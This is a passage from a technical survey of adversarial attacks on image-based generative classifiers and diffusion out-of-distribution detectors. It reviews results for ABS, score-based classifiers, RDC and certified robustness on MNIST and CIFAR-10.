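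The situation is worse for general outliers. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that PGD with a budget of 8/255 drastically shifts the scores of outlier detectors when CIFAR-10 is the normal data. Diffusion-based scores have not had a comparable test. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) evaluates DDPM-OOD on natural outliers, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) does the same for DiffPath. The main benchmarks for newer scores such as SCOPED and DUO also use natural outliers. AdvRAD's results are a poor guide to how robust these scores are.

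Many of these scores use much less noise than AdvRAD. SCOPED takes one of its two measurements at step 1, where the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 pixel levels on the schedule assumed for AdvRAD. A perturbation of 8 levels would be about six times that. The CFS features of Rouzoumka and colleagues work only with weak noise, and Javid and colleagues restrict DUO's sensitivity score to weak and moderate noise because strong noise obscures the structure it measures. In these measurements, the noise doesn't exceed the perturbation by the large margin that AdvRAD was designed to have.

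SCOPED's second measurement, at step 300, has far more noise, about 157 pixel levels on the same schedule. The detector keeps the higher of the two novelty scores, so an attacker who wants an outlier accepted has to lower both. That may make the attack harder, but a single perturbation can target both scores.

An attacker could probably cause false alarms easily in a detector that uses plain diffusion likelihood, because the exact likelihood gives the most weight to errors in fine detail, and small perturbations can increase those errors. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) proposes a different score, a likelihood ratio corrected for image complexity and built from likelihood bounds at several noise levels. There appears to be no published attack on this score.

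A useful test of the newer scores would alter only outliers that they reliably reject, such as images of house numbers for DUO. It would average the gradient over the detector's noise and include perturbation budgets of both 2/255 and 8/255.

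## Are VAE-based and diffusion-based classifiers harder to fool?

Classifiers built from VAEs or diffusion models often label attacked images correctly when a class-conditional flow would not. There is much less evidence that they can reject images that belong to none of their classes, as a novelty detector must. For example, a generative classifier could reliably choose the right class for attacked images and still label every photo of a house number as a truck.

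### One VAE for each digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten VAEs, one for each digit. A VAE's encoder is an ordinary network that an attacker can mislead, so their classifier, ABS, uses the encoders only during training. At test time, it searches for the code z that best explains the image under each digit's decoder:

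ℓ_y(x) = max_z [log p(x|z, y) − penalty for unusual codes]

The search tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. ABS then picks the digit with the highest ℓ_y.

Each decoder's log-likelihood depends on the distance between the image and the decoder's output, so a small enough change to the image is guaranteed not to change the label. Suppose an image of the digit 7 is at a distance of 3 from the closest image that the "7" decoder can produce, and at a distance of at least 7 from anything the other decoders can produce. A change of length ε alters each distance by at most ε, so if we ignore the penalty on codes, the label can't change until ε reaches (7 − 3)/2 = 2. The guarantee covered changes of up to 0.69 in ℓ2 on average, provided the search always finds the best code. The smallest successful attacks had a median length of 2.3.

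The table shows accuracy when Schott and colleagues tried all their attacks on each image. In the last column, the attacker may change 12 pixels by any amount.

| Model | Unattacked | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS with rounded pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

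ABS does badly in the ℓ∞ column because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, more than three times the median. Rounding every pixel to black or white removes many of these changes. Rounding also raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%, so much of the 77% probably comes from the rounding rather than the VAEs.

The search over codes prevents attackers from computing gradients directly, and Schott and colleagues concede that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. They therefore estimated gradients numerically, ran attacks that need no gradients, and designed an attack that moves the image towards its best reconstruction as a wrong digit. Many of the successful images looked halfway between two digits, so a person might also have hesitated. The approach worked poorly on photographs, reaching only 54% accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 before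 any attack.

### Using the class likelihoods as an alarm

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) tested four VAE-style classifiers that estimate each class likelihood from codes sampled by an encoder. On MNIST, PGD with a budget of 0.3 reduced their accuracy to between 2% and 30%. For tests on photographs, they used only the airplanes and frogs in CIFAR-10, because the two designs they tried on all ten classes were less than 50% accurate. With a budget of 0.05, the four classifiers still labelled 67% to 84% of these images correctly. Attacks that estimated gradients from the model's outputs did less damage than PGD, which suggests that the robustness was not due only to masked gradients.

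They also tested three rules for detecting attacks with the classifiers. The first rejects an image if p(x) is low, the second if p(x, y) is low for the predicted class y, and the third if the class probabilities are unusual for that class. The two likelihood rules detected successful MNIST attacks with budgets of 0.3 or more, when the distortion was obvious. These two rules missed attacks on images of airplanes and frogs with a budget of 0.1, although a person could see the changes.

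Most of these attacks targeted only the classifier. Li and colleagues also tried one that targeted the detector, which lowered the detection rate but fooled the classifier less often. They took this as a sign that an attacker can't easily fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

Tramèr and colleagues disproved this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), where they circumvented this defence and twelve others. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a technique from the 2020 paper that avoids the conflict between the two goals. The attacker picks a real image of another class and alters the input until its class scores match that image's. An airplane image with the same log-likelihoods under "airplane" and "frog" as a real frog image passes all three rules, because the rules use no other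 information about the image.

### A better density with no robustness

By 2021, diffusion models had made generative classifiers accurate on photographs. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) gave a diffusion model the class label as an extra input and made its noising process deterministic to compute an image's log-likelihood under each class. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 95.0% accuracy at 3.11 bits per dimension, better on both measures than any flow Fetaya and colleagues had trained on the same images.

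PGD then reduced its accuracy to 0%, with either an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so a generative classifier can fit well and have high accuracy without being robust. The test covered only 216 images, because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a GPU, but since the classifier got every one wrong, a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion.

### How a diffusion classifier works

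Chen and colleagues replaced the exact likelihood with the denoising error under each class label. Their diffusion classifier works as follows:

1. Add random noise ε to the image, at step t.
2. Run the network once for each class label y, so that it predicts the noise as ε_θ(xₜ, t, y).
3. Measure the squared difference between each prediction and the noise actually added.
4. Repeat at many noise levels and take a weighted average, which gives one error e_y per class.
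5. Convert the errors into class probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ_k exp(−e_k)

Suppose a photograph has an error of 10 with the label "ship", 13 with "truck" and 18 with each of the other eight labels. The classifier gives "ship" a probability of 95%. As with other generative classifiers, adding the same amount to every error would not change the probabilities, so a novelty detector would need to use the lowest error instead.

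The diffusion ELBO is the reason for treating −e_y as a log-likelihood, but the classifier works poorly with the ELBO's own weights. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, measured 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with those weights and 94.9% with the weights used to train the network. This is likely because the ELBO emphasizes fine detail, where a class label probably helps least. The more accurate version therefore doesn't strictly compare likelihoods, which may be one reason it resists attacks better than the classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues.

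The plain diffusion classifier kept only 35.9% accuracy at 8/255, so Chen and colleagues added a step that cleans the image first. Their full method, RDC, takes five gradient steps to lower the image's denoising error, without using a class label or changing any pixel value by more than 8/255. The diffusion classifier then labels the cleaned image. The table shows their results on 512 CIFAR-10 images.

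| Classifier | Unattacked | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 0.01 |
| DiffPure and an ordinary network | 91.0% | 44.5% | 72.7% | 0.60 |
| Score-based classifier | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 15.78 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 9.76 |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 1.43 |

RDC is faster than the plain version because its modified network predicts the noise for all ten classes in one pass. It still takes over 100 times as long as an ordinary network. The 75.7% is based on 512 images, so its standard error is about two percentage points.

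### Has anyone attacked RDC properly?

DiffPure's measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack. Its published accuracy at 8/255 was 71.3%, but Chen and colleagues reduced it to 44.5% by computing exact gradients through the cleaning and averaging over its random noise. RDC also uses random noise to clean images, in a chain of five gradient steps.

On 64 images, RDC's accuracy under attack was 68.75% whether the attacker averaged the gradient over one, five or ten draws of the noise.

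The chain of gradient steps is a bigger concern. The main attack on RDC was BPDA, which here computes gradients as if the cleaning left the image unchanged. Exact gradients needed too much memory except when RDC took a single cleaning step. With one step, accuracy was 69.5% under exact gradients and 69.9% under BPDA. These are close, but BPDA's approximation could be much worse over five steps. RDC with one step also does no better than the adversarially trained network in the table.

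In another experiment, Chen and colleagues placed the same cleaning in front of an ordinary network, which kept 71.7% accuracy at 8/255. Each cleaning step normally uses one randomly chosen noise level. When they averaged over all the levels, which removes much of the randomness, accuracy fell to 2.3%. They argue that the randomness smooths the classifier's response, but a weak attack on a random defence would produce the same pattern. With the diffusion classifier in place of the ordinary network, the less random cleaning still gave 73.2% accuracy, so RDC seems to depend less on randomness. No exact-gradient attack has confirmed that figure either.

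Some of the robustness seems to come from learning to remove noise. When Chen and colleagues trained the modified network directly to classify, it reached 82.5% accuracy on normal images but 0% under attack. The attack can therefore defeat this architecture when the network has not learned to denoise.

The theoretical argument that an optimal diffusion classifier would be 100% accurate under attack is weaker than it sounds, because "optimal" here means having the lowest possible error on both the training and test images. Such a model has in effect memorised the test set. An attacked photograph is still closer to its own original than to any other image, so the model labels it correctly by matching it to that original.

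*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports even higher accuracy for a diffusion classifier based on the image generator Stable Diffusion and fine-tuned on attacked images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.8% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.05 and 86.1% under an ℓ2 attack with the same numerical budget. On a 32×32 color image, the ℓ∞ budget allows changes up to 55 times as large in ℓ2 norm, yet accuracy was only about three points lower. This suggests that the ℓ∞ attack may have used its budget poorly.

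*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) tested ordinary classification layers on features from a frozen diffusion model. The results show whether denoising alone produces robust features, though these are not generative classifiers. A single linear layer kept 59.6% accuracy under APGD, a gradient attack, but only 4% under AutoAttack. Layers with an attention mechanism kept 46% to 56% under AutoAttack, more than they kept under APGD. Those figures are hard to trust, because AutoAttack includes APGD and should lower accuracy at least as much.

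### What the certificates cover

A certificate guarantees that no attack within a given radius will change the classifier's prediction. Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that the plain diffusion classifier's probabilities can change only gradually as the input changes, because each denoising error is averaged over Gaussian noise. The resulting certificate is very weak. Its radius can't exceed 0.39 in ℓ2 distance, and it averaged 0.0002 with the normal weights. Ignoring the weaker noise levels raised the average to 0.156, but this doesn't necessarily make the classifier more robust.

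To get larger radii, they used randomised smoothing, as Cao and colleagues did with AdvRAD. Here the noisy copies vote among several labels, so the certified radius depends on both the winner's share of the votes, at least p_A, and the runner-up's, at most p_B:

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Because the shares are estimates from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

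The plain diffusion classifier is designed for clean images, so Chen and colleagues (2024) built a version for noisy copies. It denoises each copy once, then measures how closely the network recovers that cleaned image under each label, using only noise levels above the copy's own. The table gives the share of 512 images it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

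| Dataset | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

No single classifier achieves all the results in a row, because the larger radii need more noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unattacked images is 91.2% for the classifiers in the first three columns but 77.3% in the last.

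Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a change of length 0.43, so the 70.7% at radius 0.5 also holds against that attack. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, which is larger than every radius in the table. The certificates therefore can't confirm RDC's 75.7%, and they also apply to a different classifier.

They also require an enormous amount of computation. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image takes up to a billion passes through the network. Classifying one ImageNet image takes about 28 hours on one GPU, even with a shortcut that discards unlikely classes early.

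A certificate guarantees that small changes to the input won't change the label, even if the label makes no sense. If 99% of the noisy copies of a house number are classified as "truck", that wrong answer gets a large certified radius. A designer could add "reject" as an eleventh label, chosen when even the lowest denoising error is above a threshold, and certify that vote the same way. Small changes then couldn't reverse a certified rejection, but this would only help with outliers that the detector already rejects.

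### Can they reject images that belong to no class?

In the most direct test, Schott and colleagues adjusted random noise to raise a classifier's probability for a chosen digit to at least 90%. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

ABS has a specific defence against this, a small constant η in its class probabilities:

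p(y|x) = (exp(α·ℓ_y) + η) / Σ_k (exp(α·ℓ_k) + η)

Here α is a scaling factor. Suppose η is 0.001 and a clear digit has a scaled likelihood of 0.1 under its own class and almost 0 under the other nine. Its top probability is 0.101/0.11, or 92%. If an image's best scaled likelihood is only 0.00001 and the other nine are far smaller, its top probability is about 10%, no better than guessing. Without η, both images would get almost 100%. Adding η makes the top probability depend on absolute likelihood, which Bayes' rule otherwise divides out. However, the test shows examples instead of a detection rate, and the attack could not use direct gradients through ABS.

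Zimmermann and colleagues blended 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, as Fetaya and colleagues had done with flows. This time the blends generally received lower likelihood than the originals, as pictures of no real object should. Yet the same classifier got every attacked image wrong. High likelihood for blends was one possible explanation for why flows are easy to attack, but removing it was not enough to make this classifier robust.

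The bias toward smooth images also remained. When Zimmermann and colleagues blurred photographs, compressed them as JPEGs or added artificial fog, likelihood rose while accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues found that their diffusion model's likelihood could distinguish normal photographs from blurred or noisy ones, but worked poorly for fog and frost. A foggy photograph of a ship still shows a ship, so these tests measure sensitivity to image quality more than the ability to reject unknown objects.

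Adversarial training can target rejection more directly. Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, trained a separate network D_k for each CIFAR-10 class to maximise

E_k[log D_k(x)] + E_other[min_δ log(1 − D_k(x + δ))]

The first average is over images of class k, and the second is over images of the other classes, which the attacker alters to look like class k. This trains each network to give attacked outliers a low score, which the adversarially trained flows and autoencoders were not trained to do. Yin treats the network's output before its final sigmoid as a log-density, up to an unknown constant. *GAT* (2019) had already used adversarially trained detectors for each class, both to detect attacks and to classify.

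Under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Yin's classifier was 72.3% accurate, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. On unattacked images, it was slightly less accurate, at 88.1% against 90.8%. These figures measure only classification, not outlier detection. Each class's network was trained to reject perturbed images from the other CIFAR-10 classes, so the frog network was trained on perturbed ships but not on house numbers. Perturbing house-number images from SVHN to raise the highest of the ten class scores would show whether the networks also give low scores to objects outside the training set.
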